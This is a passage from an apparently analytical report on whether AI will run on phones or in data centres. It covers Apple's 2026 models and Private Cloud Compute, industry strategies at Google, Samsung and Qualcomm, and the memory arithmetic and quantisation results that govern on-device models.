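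Jasani has since made money from the opposite bet. In Asia Times (2026) in May, he listed five ways his confidence in AI shares could prove mistaken, from a catastrophic cyberattack to a collapse in demand across the economy, but edge AI was not among them. He was then profiting from a steep rise in the price of memory chips, which data centres were buying in huge quantities. The rise worried him because, he wrote, such prices give developers a strong incentive to shrink the KV cache and to revisit quantisation and sparsity (using only some of a model's weights at a time). He expected most of these efforts to fail and "one or two" to succeed. Any that did would make it easier to fit a capable model on a phone, although the phone will cost more to build while memory stays expensive.

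## The device makers' view: the phone answers first and the cloud takes the rest

Phone makers and their suppliers are building for a third outcome, in which the phone answers what it can and passes the rest to a server. Choosing which model answers each request is called routing, and it depends mainly on how difficult and how sensitive the request is. A small model can tidy up a dictated message, but it may fail at planning a trip across several apps. People also may not want a company's servers to see their messages or health records. *AI's future is being split between device and cloud* (Mitchell, 2026) gives delay and cost as further reasons for firms to split the work.

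Whoever controls the phone's software has a lot of influence over where requests go. The built-in assistant receives the request first, and most owners won't know or care which model answered. If the phone can handle the request, no AI company gets paid for it. If it can't, the company behind the assistant chooses whose servers to use. Apple designs the phone, its main chip and its operating system, so it has more of this influence than anyone else.

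### Apple's five models

In June 2026, Apple announced the third generation of its Apple Foundation Models (AFM), the general-purpose models behind its AI features. Two run on the device and three on servers. They power Siri AI, a rebuilt version of Apple's assistant released to the public in September with iOS 27, the latest iPhone operating system.

| Model | Where it runs | What it does |
|---|---|---|
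| AFM 3 Core | All devices that support Apple's AI features | General text and image tasks |
| AFM 3 Core Advanced | Apple's most capable devices | Expressive voices, more accurate dictation |
| AFM 3 Cloud | Servers with Apple's own chips | Most server work, including questions about images |
| ADM 3 Cloud (Image) | Servers with Apple's own chips | Image Playground, custom emoji, photo editing |
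| AFM 3 Cloud Pro | Nvidia chips in Google's data centres | Complex reasoning, and agent tasks that use other software |

The two device models are the ones with 3 billion and 20 billion parameters. Apple gave no sizes for the server models.

Apple's graders compared the new models with those of 2025. On text, they preferred AFM 3 Core, the small phone model, for 45.6% of prompts and its predecessor for 23.3%, with no preference on the rest. They preferred AFM 3 Cloud, the server model, for 64.7% and its predecessor for 8.7%, a wider margin. These results give no evidence that the phone is catching up, but they don't prove that the gap has grown, because the two comparisons were separate and Apple published no text comparison for its 20-billion-parameter model.

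The improvement from AFM 3 Cloud to Cloud Pro looks smaller. Apple reports that graders' overall satisfaction rose by roughly 10% for text and 14% for image understanding, a modest gain for a model that needs Nvidia chips in another company's data centres. However, the graders judged single responses, and Apple built Cloud Pro largely for agent tasks, where a small improvement at each step can decide whether the whole task succeeds.

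### What Private Cloud Compute promises

A server normally has to decrypt a request before it can answer, which gives the company running it a chance to read or store what the user wrote. Private Cloud Compute, which Apple launched in 2024, is a server system designed to remove that chance, even for Apple. All three server models run on it. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* names five requirements, which amount to the following:

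- Stateless computation: the server uses a request only to produce the answer and keeps nothing afterwards.
- Enforceable guarantees: the system's design enforces the promises, so users do not have to rely on company policy.
- No privileged runtime access: Apple's engineers have no special way into a running server, even during a fault.
- Non-targetability: an attacker cannot pick out one person's requests without attacking the system as a whole.
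- Verifiable transparency: outside researchers can check that the servers run the software Apple has published.

To make that last check possible, Apple publishes the software for each release and enters a cryptographic fingerprint of it in a public log. Before a phone sends a request, the server must present an attestation, a signed statement of the software it is running. The phone can then compare the attestation with the log, as Converge Digest explains. If Apple published a version that secretly stored conversations, researchers might find the change, and phones would refuse to use a server running a version that Apple had left out of the log.

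Apple also supplies research tools and, through its bug bounty programme, access to live servers in a research mode. Few cloud services allow this much inspection. Ordinary users still depend on researchers to inspect the servers, and everyone depends on the chips that sign the attestations.

Apple used to make the server chips itself, but the servers in Google's data centres combine Nvidia's graphics processors with Intel processors and Google's Titan security chip. Apple therefore keeps a permanent ledger of every piece of Google hardware in the system. For any part that could leak user data, it requires proof from at least two independent suppliers, so that one compromised supplier would not be enough to expose the data. Apple still controls the software, and its devices reject any version it has not approved.

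Apple said in June that it would phase in the full set of protections on Google's machines over the summer. In early July it added a notice that asks users for permission before a feature sends data to Google Cloud. *Apple adds new popup for AI features that send data to Google* (Christoffel, 2026) reports that the notice appeared in iOS 27, then in testing, and in iOS 26, where some apps had already started using Google's servers. Some requests could therefore reach those servers before all the protections were in place.

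Private Cloud Compute also weakens the privacy argument for running AI on the phone. Someone who trusts it can let a large model read their messages without giving up much privacy. Apple's privacy engineering may therefore increase the amount of work people are willing to send to a data centre.

### What Apple takes from Google

Google is involved in all five models, including the two on the phone. Apple describes the family as "custom-built in collaboration with Google" and says the work drew on the technologies behind Gemini, Google's own models. Apple trained the models on TPUs, the AI chips that Google designs and rents through its cloud.

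Apple's software chief, Craig Federighi, told reporters that the company does not use the Gemini app, the models Google offers its customers or the infrastructure Google uses to serve them (Miller, 2026, *Craig Federighi details Apple's collaboration with Google for Siri AI*). Siri AI does not get its knowledge from Google Search either. In *Siri AI is powered by Gemini models, but is not Gemini*, Lovejoy (2026) blames Google for some of the confusion because it uses the name Gemini for both its models and its assistant.

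This leaves open how much of Gemini is inside Apple's models. "Leveraging the technologies" could mean that Apple started from Gemini's weights, trained on Gemini's outputs or borrowed methods. In the first two cases, even a request that never leaves the phone would depend on earlier investment in a frontier model. Google could earn money from local answers through a licence fee from Apple.

The size of any such payment is not public. InfoQ (2026) reported in July that the financial terms, the capacity Apple had committed to and the Google Cloud regions involved were undisclosed. It described the arrangement as an expansion, with Apple's own servers still running alongside Google's. Nvidia and Google Cloud have confirmed that the new servers use Nvidia's Blackwell chips, but have not said how many. The deal shows that Apple wanted more than its own data centres could offer, but outsiders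 cannot tell whether it matters much to Google's revenue.

### Why privacy helps Apple distribute its models

An outside chatbot may be much more capable than Siri AI and still be unable to answer "When does my mother's flight land?" It would first need to find the email or text message with the flight number. For such requests, access to personal information can matter more than the quality of the model.

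In *iOS and iPadOS 27* (Viticci, 2026), Federico Viticci, editor of the Apple news site MacStories, thinks Siri AI has three advantages that no other company can match: it is built into the phone, has a store of personal context about the phone's owner, and can use and retrieve data from apps. Apple's privacy promises give people a reason to allow all this. They also give Apple a reason to keep the personal context on the device rather than hand it to whichever AI company has the best model at the time.

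This changes what "good enough" means in the bear case. Siri AI can be worse than ChatGPT at mathematics or law and still take over many everyday requests, as long as it is competent at tasks for which ChatGPT lacks the necessary information. But language models weren't doing many of those tasks before, so Siri AI can do a lot of them without taking any business from OpenAI.

Apple gives developers a similar reason to start with the phone. Their apps can use the on-device model through the Foundation Models framework without a usage fee. Developers who prefer another model can run it on the device with Core AI, a separate framework that Apple's *What's new in AI & machine learning* advertises as having "zero token costs".

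The Foundation Models framework now also works with cloud models, including Claude and Gemini, and an app can switch between models during a session. A recipe app could use the phone's model to identify the ingredients in a photo, then call Claude to plan a week of meals around someone's allergies. The developer would pay only for the second step. Without a common interface, the developer might have sent both steps to Claude to write and test less code.

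The interface makes it easier both to leave a cloud model and to add one. A developer who would never have built an AI feature at full cloud prices might build it if most requests are free, and pay for the few that need Claude. Apple also offers its own server model, but only to apps with fewer than 2 million first-time downloads from the App Store. The limit makes sense if Apple wants to help small developers without paying to serve the most popular apps. Once an app passes the limit, its developer must use the phone's model or another cloud provider.

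### How people received the new Siri

Reviewers liked Siri AI more than its models. In July, after a month with a test version, Viticci predicted in *Siri AI and Apple's Trickle-Up Strategy* (2026) that it would probably be "a massive success" and that its chatbot abilities would pose a serious threat to OpenAI. By September, he called it "a breath of fresh air" but found the underlying models "subpar compared to the competition". He could not see Siri AI replacing ChatGPT for anything beyond simple factual questions. Viticci uses AI agents heavily, so he may be harder to please than most iPhone owners.

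The technology journalist David Pogue tried 125 requests on the new Siri. Christoffel (2026) reported the results in *Here are 100+ things Siri AI can do on your iPhone*, a headline that suggests most of the requests worked. A list of successes shows an assistant's range better than its reliability, which matters because an owner who makes the same request every day will notice if it fails one time in ten.

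Reliability was the main complaint by November. Stinson (2026), in *Some iPhone Owners Say Siri AI Is Far From Intelligent Now*, collected examples from Reddit. One shopper asked Siri AI to read out the remaining items on a grocery list, and it repeatedly skipped some. Others could not get it to turn on their lights or understand their accents. People with complaints are more likely to post, so these examples are poor evidence of how often Siri AI fails. The posts also don't show whether the phone or a server handled each request, and a missed command may have nothing to do with the size of the model.

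Stinson also reports that Siri AI was still labelled a beta, and that owners had to switch it on in settings and could go back to "Siri Classic". The bear case relies on Apple making its main AI product the default, but Apple had not yet done so two months after the launch of iOS 27. Apple has continued to improve Siri AI, adding five languages and a better memory for users' preferences in iOS 27.2.

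Apple can take its time with AI because people have been buying iPhones for other reasons. According to Snell (2026), in *He admit it!*, iPhone revenue grew by around 20% in each of the four quarters to September 2026, and the new Siri was not available to the public for almost all of that period.

### Google, Samsung and Qualcomm

Google also has models that can run on phones. Gemini Nano is a small model that Android apps can use on phones able to run it, and some models in Google's open-weight Gemma family are also small enough for a phone. But Google does not make most Android phones and cannot decide how much memory they have. This helps explain why, as Ben Evans points out, few Android phones in use can run Google's new features.

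Google's head of devices, Rick Osterloh, described the company's approach at a Qualcomm event in September, according to the Korean report *Google: Agentic AI Is Hard to Achieve Without Deep Cooperation With Qualcomm* (Ahn, 2026). He saw a huge shift towards systems that combine local and cloud processing, with the phone's heat and computing power limiting the local part. He also wanted the assistant to remember a user's history and preferences across phones, cars and PCs, and a server is the obvious place to keep a record that all those devices can reach.

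Osterloh said token use had increased sevenfold in a year and that Gemini had reached a billion monthly users. He didn't say how much of that use was on phones and how much was in the cloud. Google pays for the servers that run Gemini, and many people use it for free, so moving their easy questions onto phones would save Google money. Google also sells computing to other companies, including Apple. A shift to phones would hurt Google less than it would hurt an AI company whose only revenue is subscriptions and token fees, but Google has spent too much on data centres to want the shift to go very far.

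Samsung has less control over routing than Apple or Google. It makes the phones, but Google develops the operating system, and starting with the Galaxy S25 in early 2025, a long press of the side button opens Gemini by default. Samsung's Galaxy AI features run partly on the phone and partly in the cloud. Users can choose to keep all processing on the phone, but they then lose the features that need a server. If Samsung adds memory to its phones, Google's assistant may benefit as much as Samsung's features do.

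Samsung is also one of the world's largest makers of memory chips. It sells DRAM for phones and HBM for data centres, so it can profit wherever the models run. High memory prices raise both the cost of building its phones and the profits of its chip business.

Qualcomm's chief executive, Cristiano Amon, rejected the bear case at a UBS investor conference in December 2026, although his company designs phone processors and would seem to have the most to gain from it. "The cloud will continue to grow," he said, adding that a new AI chip for phones "doesn't take away anything from the cloud". Simons (2026) quotes the remarks in *Qualcomm will announce AI companion chip for Android phones at MWC*. MWC is the mobile industry's annual show, which takes place in March 2027.

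The new chip will sit beside a phone's main processor and put computing power close to the memory, so data has less distance to travel. Amon said he developed it because frontier AI companies had told him they needed to run a 100-billion-parameter model on a phone by 2028, with all-day battery life. Qualcomm's best current phone chip supports mixture-of-experts models of up to 30 billion parameters, but Simons found no figure for how fast it runs them.

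Amon gives the same date as Baker, and the customers he describes are the companies that Baker's bear case would hurt. They may be asking because a local model would save them the cost of answering free users, and an agent on the phone could operate the owner's apps. Amon had made a similar claim on a podcast in October, when he added that "AI companies are starting to do phones", as Constantin (2026) reports in *Cristiano Amon*. His example was a Chinese phone built around ByteDance's Doubao assistant. An AI company with its own phone would control the routing instead of having to accept Apple's or Google's choices.

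Amon would not name the companies, so nobody can check how firm their plans are. Today's phones also have far too little memory for a model that size. At 4 bits per weight, 100 billion parameters fill 50 gigabytes, more than four times the total memory of the iPhones that run Apple's larger model. Amon said memory prices had risen five- to sixfold and blamed them for a 20% fall in the smartphone market in 2026. Elon Musk replied "Problem is RAM supply" to a post about the 2028 target.

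In the October interview, Amon argued that some work has to happen on the phone because the phone holds the owner's personal context, sensor data and apps. His interviewer, Alex Heath, pointed out that personal agents such as Muse and Grok Bot run their web browsers on computers in the cloud. In that design, the phone serves mainly as a screen, however powerful its chip. The design suits jobs that involve only websites, but an agent that needs the owner's messages or location has more reason to run on the phone.

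Amon has called it meaningless to argue over whether cloud or edge will be the centre of AI, according to the Korean report *The Next Wave Is Local AI* (Ahn, 2026). He was speaking with Ramin Hasani, whose company Liquid AI develops small models for devices and wants them on half the world's devices by 2029. Even Hasani expected a hybrid of the two, although he thought the cloud was getting disproportionate attention.

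This view suits Qualcomm's changing business. Phones brought in about 72% of its revenue at the end of 2025, according to GSMA Intelligence's *Qualcomm Investor Day 2026*, and Qualcomm wants data centres to bring in a third by its 2029 financial year. Qualcomm (2026) presented its data-centre strategy to investors in June, along with a forecast that AI agents would prompt people to upgrade their devices. In September, Qualcomm (2026) announced that it would develop several generations of custom AI chips for Amazon's data centres. Its chief executive therefore has an incentive to tell investors that both markets will grow, so his remarks are weak evidence about demand, though they do show where Qualcomm is investing.

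### Does Apple's design take work away from the cloud?

Baker expected Apple to back up a private phone model with "god models" in the cloud. Apple's 2026 design adds a middle layer of server models on Apple's own chips, and the model in the top layer falls well short of a "god model". Viticci describes Apple's new models as "vastly behind" the frontier on benchmarks. Hard requests that Siri AI sends to the cloud can therefore increase demand for data centres without increasing demand for frontier models.

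AI companies were never paid for most of what Apple's larger phone model is known to do. The features Apple highlights for it are dictation and spoken voices, and Apple compared both with its own older software. Graders preferred the new dictation to the old by 44.7% to 17.6%, but iPhone owners had not been paying OpenAI for the old version.

Some people who used to open ChatGPT will now ask Siri AI, and Apple decides where those requests go. It can answer the easy ones on the phone, send most of the others to its own servers and reserve Google's for the hardest. Siri AI will also attract requests from people who never used a chatbot, and it may use a language model for jobs that the old Siri handled with much simpler software.

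An invented example shows how these effects can combine. Suppose an iPhone owner used to send ChatGPT 100 requests a month. After updating to iOS 27, she sends it 40 and gives the other 60 to Siri AI, along with 60 new ones that she would not have typed into an app. Of those 120, the phone answers 60, Apple's own servers 50 and Google Cloud 10. Data centres still handle 100 of her requests a month, as before. But OpenAI gets 60% fewer requests from her, and half of the cloud work now runs on Apple's chips, where it earns nothing for Nvidia or the large cloud companies.

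Apple has not published how much of Siri AI's work runs on the phone and how much runs in the cloud. On the November earnings call, however, its finance chief, Kevan Parekh, told investors that cloud costs for Siri AI would appear in the services business as more customers received it, and that they would affect the company's profit margin. Apple's design therefore generates enough cloud work for Parekh to mention. Apple did not say on the call how much of that work had moved from other chatbots and how much was new.

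Parekh also said that Apple will treat Siri AI as part of what people buy with an iPhone, as it already does with Maps. It will set aside a portion of the phone's price and count it as revenue over the life of the device. If that portion were $40 spread over four years, Apple would have $10 a year to set against the cost of the owner's requests, whether she made ten a month or a thousand. A rival that charges $20 a month for a chatbot has to compete with an assistant whose local and cloud answers both seem free.

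This arrangement gives Apple a strong reason to move work onto the phone over time. Apple receives a fixed amount for each device and pays for every answer from a server, so it keeps the savings when the phone answers instead. In the example, if the phone's share of Siri AI's requests rose from half to 80%, the data centres' total would fall from 100 to 64. But the savings have to cover the cost of the extra memory that a better phone model needs, and Apple's chief executive, John Ternus, expects memory prices to keep rising beyond the December quarter.

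Apple limits how much its customers can use the cloud features each day. Subscribers to iCloud+, its paid storage plan, get a higher limit. An iPhone owner who wants more cloud AI from Siri therefore pays Apple for it, and Apple decides how much of the work to pass on to Google.

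## How much memory a model needs and how far quantisation shrinks it

To run on a phone, a model has to fit in the phone's DRAM alongside the operating system and open apps. Its weights take up a fixed amount of space, and its KV cache grows as the conversation gets longer.

### The weights

A byte has 8 bits, so the memory that the weights fill is:

memory in bytes = parameters × bits per weight ÷ 8

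Developers usually release a model with 16 bits per weight. At that precision, a 3-billion-parameter model, the size of Apple's basic phone model, needs 3 billion × 16 ÷ 8 = 6 billion bytes of memory, or 6 gigabytes. At 4 bits per weight, it needs a quarter of that, or 1.5 gigabytes.

| Parameters | 16 bits | 4 bits | 2 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion | 6 GB | 1.5 GB | 0.75 GB |
| 8 billion | 16 GB | 4 GB | 2 GB |
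| 20 billion | 40 GB | 10 GB | 5 GB |
| 1 trillion | 2,000 GB | 500 GB | 250 GB |

The bottom row rules out the most literal reading of the bear case. Even at one bit per weight, a trillion-parameter model would fill 125 gigabytes, about ten times the DRAM of a good phone. Fitting it into 6 gigabytes would mean packing about 20 weights into every bit. To run on a phone, Baker's "pruned down version" of a leading model will have to drop most of its weights and store the rest in far fewer bits.

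Apple's larger phone model has 20 billion parameters, so the 20-billion row applies to it. At 4 bits, the model would take 10 of an iPhone's 12 gigabytes of memory and leave too little for everything else. Apple avoids this by keeping the full model in flash storage and loading only part of it into DRAM.

### The KV cache

A language model is a stack of layers, and most layers compare the current token with the earlier ones. For these comparisons the model keeps two lists of numbers for every earlier token, a key and a value. Each layer has several sets of them, known as KV heads. The size of the cache is therefore:

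cache in bytes = 2 × layers × KV heads × numbers per head × tokens × bytes per number

Meta's published configuration for Llama 3.2-3B has 28 layers, 8 key-value (KV) heads and 128 numbers per head. At 2 bytes per number, each token adds 2 × 28 × 8 × 128 × 2 = 114,688 bytes to the KV cache, where the first 2 accounts for storing both keys and values. A conversation of 8,000 tokens, or about 6,000 words, needs about 0.92 gigabytes of cache. The model's weights take up about 1.6 gigabytes at 4 bits, so the cache increases the memory needed by more than half.

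Meta kept the cache this small by having the 24 attention heads in each layer share 8 sets of keys and values. Without the sharing, the cache would take about 2.8 gigabytes. Software can also quantise the cache to 8 bits per number, which would shrink it to 0.46 gigabytes.

Phone apps mostly deal with the problem by keeping conversations short. Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models, says in its *Mobile Device Benchmark Set Methodology* that realistic limits on phones are often under 4,000 tokens. That is enough for an email or a short article, but not for a long contract.

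### What phones have to offer

| Phone | DRAM |
|---|---|
| iPhone 18 Pro and Pro Max | 12 GB |
| Galaxy S26 Ultra | 12 GB, or 16 GB with 1 TB of storage |
| Pixel 11 Pro and Pro XL | 12 GB, or 16 GB with 512 GB or more of storage |
| iPhone 17 | 8 GB |
| Google's mid-range Pixel A-series | 8 GB |

Apple does not advertise how much DRAM its phones have. MacRumors' *iPhone 18 Pro and iPhone 18 Pro Max* (2026) took the iPhone figures from Xcode, Apple's software for app developers. Google and Samsung publish the figures for their phones, and Samsung does so in *Galaxy S26 Ultra*.

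Baker expected phones to grow "bigger and bulkier" to hold more DRAM. That did not happen in the first year of his three-year forecast. The iPhone 18 Pro has the same 12 gigabytes as the iPhone 17 Pro, and the cheapest Pixel 11 Pro has 12 gigabytes, down from 16 in the previous model. Google confirmed the cut and blamed a shortage of memory chips (PhoneArena, 2026).

Apple and Google require 12 gigabytes of memory for their best AI features. TechSpot's *iOS 27's most advanced on-device AI needs 12GB of RAM* (2026) reported that only three iPhones then on sale could run Apple's larger model: the 17 Pro, the 17 Pro Max and the iPhone Air. The same minimum applies to iPads and Macs. The ordinary iPhone 17 has too little memory for the larger model but can run the 3-billion-parameter model.

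Gemini Intelligence, Google's package of AI features for Android, requires a phone with at least 12 gigabytes of memory, a flagship processor and a recent version of Gemini Nano, according to a Google footnote. heise online's *Gemini Intelligence with high hardware requirements for smartphones* points out that these requirements exclude most entry-level and mid-range phones. They apparently also exclude the Pixel 9 series, even though its Pro models have 16 gigabytes, so more memory alone would not make every older phone eligible.

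A model cannot use all of a phone's DRAM. PrismML, a start-up that compresses models to run on phones, says a 12-gigabyte iPhone lets a single app use only about 6 gigabytes, which must hold both the model and its cache (The Decoder, *Bonsai 27B is a full open reasoning model*). If the cache takes 1 gigabyte, the rest can hold about 10 billion parameters at 4 bits each.

A phone maker can reserve memory for its own model. Android Authority's *The Pixel 10 comes with 12GB of RAM* (2025) found that the Pixel 10 permanently sets aside about 3 gigabytes for Google's AI, so that it can respond without first loading several gigabytes from storage. That leaves 8 or so gigabytes for apps and games, even if the owner never uses the AI features.

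Artificial Analysis sets a more generous limit, counting a model as phone-sized if its quantised weights and a cache for 8,000 tokens fit together in 8 gigabytes. This allows for about 14 billion parameters at 4 bits. Its *Benchmarking pocket-scale inference* describes tests on an iPhone 17 Pro and a Galaxy S26 Ultra, both with 12 gigabytes of memory. Some models within the size limit did not fit on the phone or took too long, and the results page marks them.

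### How quantisation works

Quantisation replaces each weight with a small whole number. In its simplest form it has four steps:

1. Divide the weights into groups of neighbours, often 128 at a time.
2. Find the largest weight in the group, ignoring minus signs, and divide it by the largest whole number available. The result is the group's scale factor. Four bits can represent 16 whole numbers, for example from −8 to 7, so here the divisor is 7.
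3. Divide every weight in the group by the scale factor, round to the nearest whole number and store the results, along with the scale factor itself.
4. When the model runs, multiply each whole number by the scale factor to get back an approximate weight.

Take a group of only six weights, the largest of which is 0.70. The scale factor is 0.70 ÷ 7 = 0.10.

| Original weight | Divided by 0.10 | Stored number | Restored weight |
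|---|---|---|---|
| 0.12 | 1.2 | 1 | 0.10 |
| −0.34 | −3.4 | −3 | −0.30 |
| 0.07 | 0.7 | 1 | 0.10 |
| 0.70 | 7.0 | 7 | 0.70 |
| −0.21 | −2.1 | −2 | −0.20 |
| 0.03 | 0.3 | 0 | 0 |

No weight has changed by more than 0.05, half the scale factor, but 0.12 and 0.07 are now the same number, and 0.03 has become zero. A model can tolerate many small errors like these because each output combines thousands of weights, and the errors partly cancel out.

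Outliers, weights much larger than their neighbours, do more damage. If the 0.70 in the example were 2.80, the scale factor would rise to 0.40 and the other five weights would lose most of their information. The weights 0.12, 0.07 and 0.03 would all become zero, while −0.34 and −0.21 would both become −0.40.

Smaller groups limit the damage, since an outlier makes only the weights in its own group less accurate, but they need more scale factors. A 16-bit scale factor shared by 128 weights adds an eighth of a bit to each. If only 32 weights share it, it adds half a bit, which is a lot if the aim is 2 bits per weight. Developers can also store the outliers separately at higher precision, or rotate the weights so that large values are spread over many of them.

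GPTQ, a widely used earlier method, rounds a layer's weights one column at a time and adjusts the remaining columns to make up for the rounding errors so far. Newer methods often use its result as a starting point.

A "4-bit" file is larger than the formula suggests, partly because of the scale factors and partly because developers often keep the most sensitive parts of a model at higher precision, especially the tables that turn tokens into numbers and back. In *ThinkBit*, Sukthanker and Cameron (2026) found that a popular 4-bit version of Qwen3-1.7B, one of Alibaba's open-weight models, averages 5.2 bits per parameter, and that versions labelled 2-bit average between 2.8 and 3.6. The one-bit model in PrismML's *Bonsai-8B-mlx-1bit* is only 12.8 times smaller than the 16-bit original, which works out at 1.25 bits per weight.

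### Rounding during training

GPTQ is a form of post-training quantisation, which compresses a model that has already been trained. The developer runs sample text through the model and chooses the whole numbers and scale factors that best preserve its behaviour, which takes only hours. Volunteers use post-training quantisation to produce most of the compressed models that people download.

Quantisation-aware training takes more computing. The developer keeps a precise copy of every weight and continues training the model, but rounds the weights each time the model processes text. The model therefore makes its predictions with the coarse weights the phone will use, and training corrects the resulting mistakes. A tiny change to a weight usually leaves the rounded number the same, so it gives no signal about which way to adjust the weight. Developers usually solve this by calculating corrections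 as if no rounding had taken place. These corrections add up in the precise copy until the weight rounds to a different whole number. In most recent work, developers train the quantised model to match the predictions of the original 16-bit model.

Few of the stored weights need to change. In one of Sukthanker and Cameron's experiments, a long run of this training altered only 6.4% of them, each by a single step. Scale factors matter more than one might expect. After an initial rounding to about 2 bits, Qwen3-1.7B solved 14.8% of the problems on MATH-500, a set of 500 high-school competition problems. Retraining the scale factors and a few other settings, together under 1% of the model, raised the score to 47.5% without changing any stored weights.

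Apple used quantisation-aware training for its 2026 models and says it compressed them "substantially while maintaining high accuracy". It did not give the number of bits or the size of the accuracy loss, so the best evidence comes from open-weight models.

### What is lost at each level

Quantising a model's weights to 8 bits reduces its performance very little. Sukthanker and Cameron cite tests in which both 8-bit and 4-bit versions nearly match the original across academic and practical tasks. Very small models are more sensitive to quantisation. In Sukthanker and Cameron's own measurements, Qwen3-0.6B scored 76.0% on MATH-500 at 8 bits and 69.2% at 4 bits.

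At 4 bits, the somewhat larger Qwen3-1.7B scored 90.8% on the same problems, against 91.2% for the original. Its score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, did not fall, but its score on HumanEval, a programming test, dropped from 41.5% to 33.5%. *Quantization Inflates Reasoning* (2026) found a similar pattern in the Qwen3 and Phi-4 models. At 4 bits, scores for general knowledge barely fell, while those for difficult reasoning fell more, especially in small models. Qwen3-4B lost a lot on AIME, a hard mathematics competition for high-school students. Most of Qwen3-30B's losses on reasoning tests were under four points.

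The same study found that low-bit models may write more tokens to reach the same answer, which would cancel some of the time and memory saved on a phone. Researchers disagree about how common this effect is, and Sukthanker and Cameron cite another team that found no increase.

Below 4 bits, a model's accuracy depends heavily on the quantisation method. The table shows the percentage of problems that two sizes of Qwen3 solved in Sukthanker and Cameron's tests. ThinkBit is their own method, and Bonsai is PrismML's family of models.

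| Version | Average bits | 1.7B, MATH-500 | 1.7B, AIME | 8B, MATH-500 | 8B, AIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 16 | 91.2 | 41.4 | 96.9 | 71.2 |
| Standard "2-bit" download | 3.2–3.6 | 41.9 | 0.1 | 91.1 | 45.6 |
| Smallest "2-bit" download | 2.5–2.8 | 1.0 | 0.0 | 35.2 | 1.0 |
| ThinkBit | 2.0–2.4 | 73.0 | 12.3 | 92.2 | 46.9 |
| Ternary Bonsai | about 2.1 | 46.4 | 1.4 | 83.7 | 24.4 |
| 1-bit Bonsai | about 1.1 | 28.7 | 0.7 | 71.8 | 12.6 |

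Larger models lost much less accuracy under heavy compression on MATH-500. ThinkBit lowered the 1.7-billion-parameter model's score by 18 points, the 8-billion model's by fewer than 5, and a 14-billion model's by fewer than 3. That favours the bear case, because the larger models are the ones phones could not hold without heavy compression. On AIME, a harder test, the 14-billion model still fell from 73.6% to 57.7%.

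ThinkBit gets these results by estimating how much rounding each layer would hurt the model's predictions, then giving sensitive layers 3 bits and limiting most of the others to the values −1, 0 and 1. It then searches for good whole numbers, retrains the scale factors and finishes with quantisation-aware training. The training data used in this last stage matters as much as the rounding. When complete worked solutions to long problems were added, the smallest model's MATH-500 score rose from 46.7% to 73.0% with no change in file size.

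*What Makes Low-Bit Quantization-Aware Training Work for Reasoning LLMs?* (2026) shows the value of extra training even more clearly. Qwen3-4B with 2-bit weights solved 4.8% of the MATH-500 problems when quantised with GPTQ alone, and 78.3% after quantisation-aware training designed for reasoning.

Heavily quantised models often fail to finish their reasoning. A 2-bit model may repeat itself until it reaches its length limit. The original Qwen3-1.7B completed its reasoning 99% of the time, but the downloadable 2-bit versions did so only about half the time. *Extreme Low-Bit Inference in Reasoning Models* (Alimaskina, Rudas and colleagues, 2026) describes software that detects these loops and helps the model out of them, which raised a 2-bit Qwen3-8B's score on MATH-500 from 17.2% to 74.2%. The model could therefore still solve many of the problems it had failed. However, the method sometimes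 uses 16-bit computation, and a phone doesn't have enough memory for a full 16-bit copy of an 8-billion-parameter model.

Standard tests can miss damage of this kind. When Sukthanker and Cameron removed the stages of their method one at a time, the average score on seven common multiple-choice and word-prediction tests stayed within 1.5 points, while the MATH-500 score fell by 6 to 15 points. The common tests only require the model to rate a few possible answers or predict the next word, which doesn't take a long chain of reasoning. A phone maker could truthfully report that compression left its model's test scores intact, and users could still find the model worse at tasks that take many steps.

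Quantisation may cause additional problems with long documents. Earlier evaluations reviewed by Sukthanker and Cameron found that it affects dialogue and long-context tasks differently from basic language tasks. Good scores on short questions therefore do not show that a 2-bit model can find one clause in a 40-page lease. For now this has limited practical importance on phones, where memory and short context limits would stop most people from using a model on documents that long.

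### One bit per weight

In July, PrismML (2026) announced Bonsai 27B, the most ambitious phone model so far. It is a compressed version of Alibaba's Qwen3.6-27B, a reasoning model that can also read images and use tools. At 16 bits per weight, the model would need about 54 gigabytes of memory. The one-bit version, in which each weight has only two possible values, needs 3.9 gigabytes, which leaves an app on an iPhone 17 Pro about 2 gigabytes for the cache.

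On 15 benchmarks run by PrismML, the original averaged 85.0 points, the ternary version 80.5 and the one-bit version 76.1. The company describes this as keeping 95% and 90% of the original's performance. The loss looks larger when measured by points missed, which rose from 15 for the original to about 24 for the one-bit version. Mathematics and coding stayed "virtually unaffected", while the largest losses were in image understanding and in two skills that an agent on a phone would need, following instructions and using tools.

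Sukthanker and Cameron got quite different results for the smaller Bonsai models. The one-bit 8-billion-parameter model lost 25 points on MATH-500 and most of its ability on AIME, but it scored 61.0% on the programming test, close to the original's 63.4%. The larger model may have lost less accuracy simply because it is larger, as happened with ThinkBit. PrismML's average also covers many kinds of task, so it would not necessarily show a severe loss on the hardest mathematics.

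A model can take up more memory than its file size suggests, because processors handle 4-bit and 8-bit numbers conveniently and software often pads smaller ones to fit. PrismML's ternary 27-billion-parameter model should take 5.9 gigabytes, but The Decoder lists 7.2 and 8.5 gigabytes for the two downloadable packages. When Sukthanker and Cameron ran their 8-billion-parameter model, its 2.1-gigabyte file took up about 6 gigabytes of memory because the software they used kept the weights in 4-bit containers. Better software should fix this without new hardware, but until it does, some models that are small enough for a phone in theory will not fit.

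### A larger model or more bits?

For a fixed amount of memory, a larger model quantised to as few as about 4 bits per weight is a better choice than a smaller model at higher precision. Qwen3-1.7B at 4 bits takes up 1.1 gigabytes, about as much as Qwen3-0.6B would at 16 bits. The larger model scores 90.8% on MATH-500. The smaller one scores 76.0% at 8 bits and would probably not score much higher at 16.

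Below 4 bits, whether a larger model is better than a 4-bit smaller model of about the same size depends on the task. PrismML's one-bit version of the 8-billion-parameter model and the 4-bit version of the 1.7-billion one each take up just under 1.2 gigabytes. The larger model is far better at programming, scoring 61.0% against 33.5%, and slightly better on general knowledge, but it scores only 71.8% on MATH-500 against the smaller model's 90.8%. The one-bit model would be the better choice for an assistant that mostly answers short questions and writes small scripts, but it would be much worse for long reasoning.

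The quality of the compression can also determine whether a larger model outscores a smaller one. The smallest 2-bit download of the 14-billion-parameter model takes 4.5 gigabytes and scores 85.2% on MATH-500, while the standard download of the 8-billion-parameter model takes 3.3 gigabytes and scores 91.1%. ThinkBit's version of the 14-billion-parameter model takes 3.7 gigabytes and scores 94.8%, higher than both.

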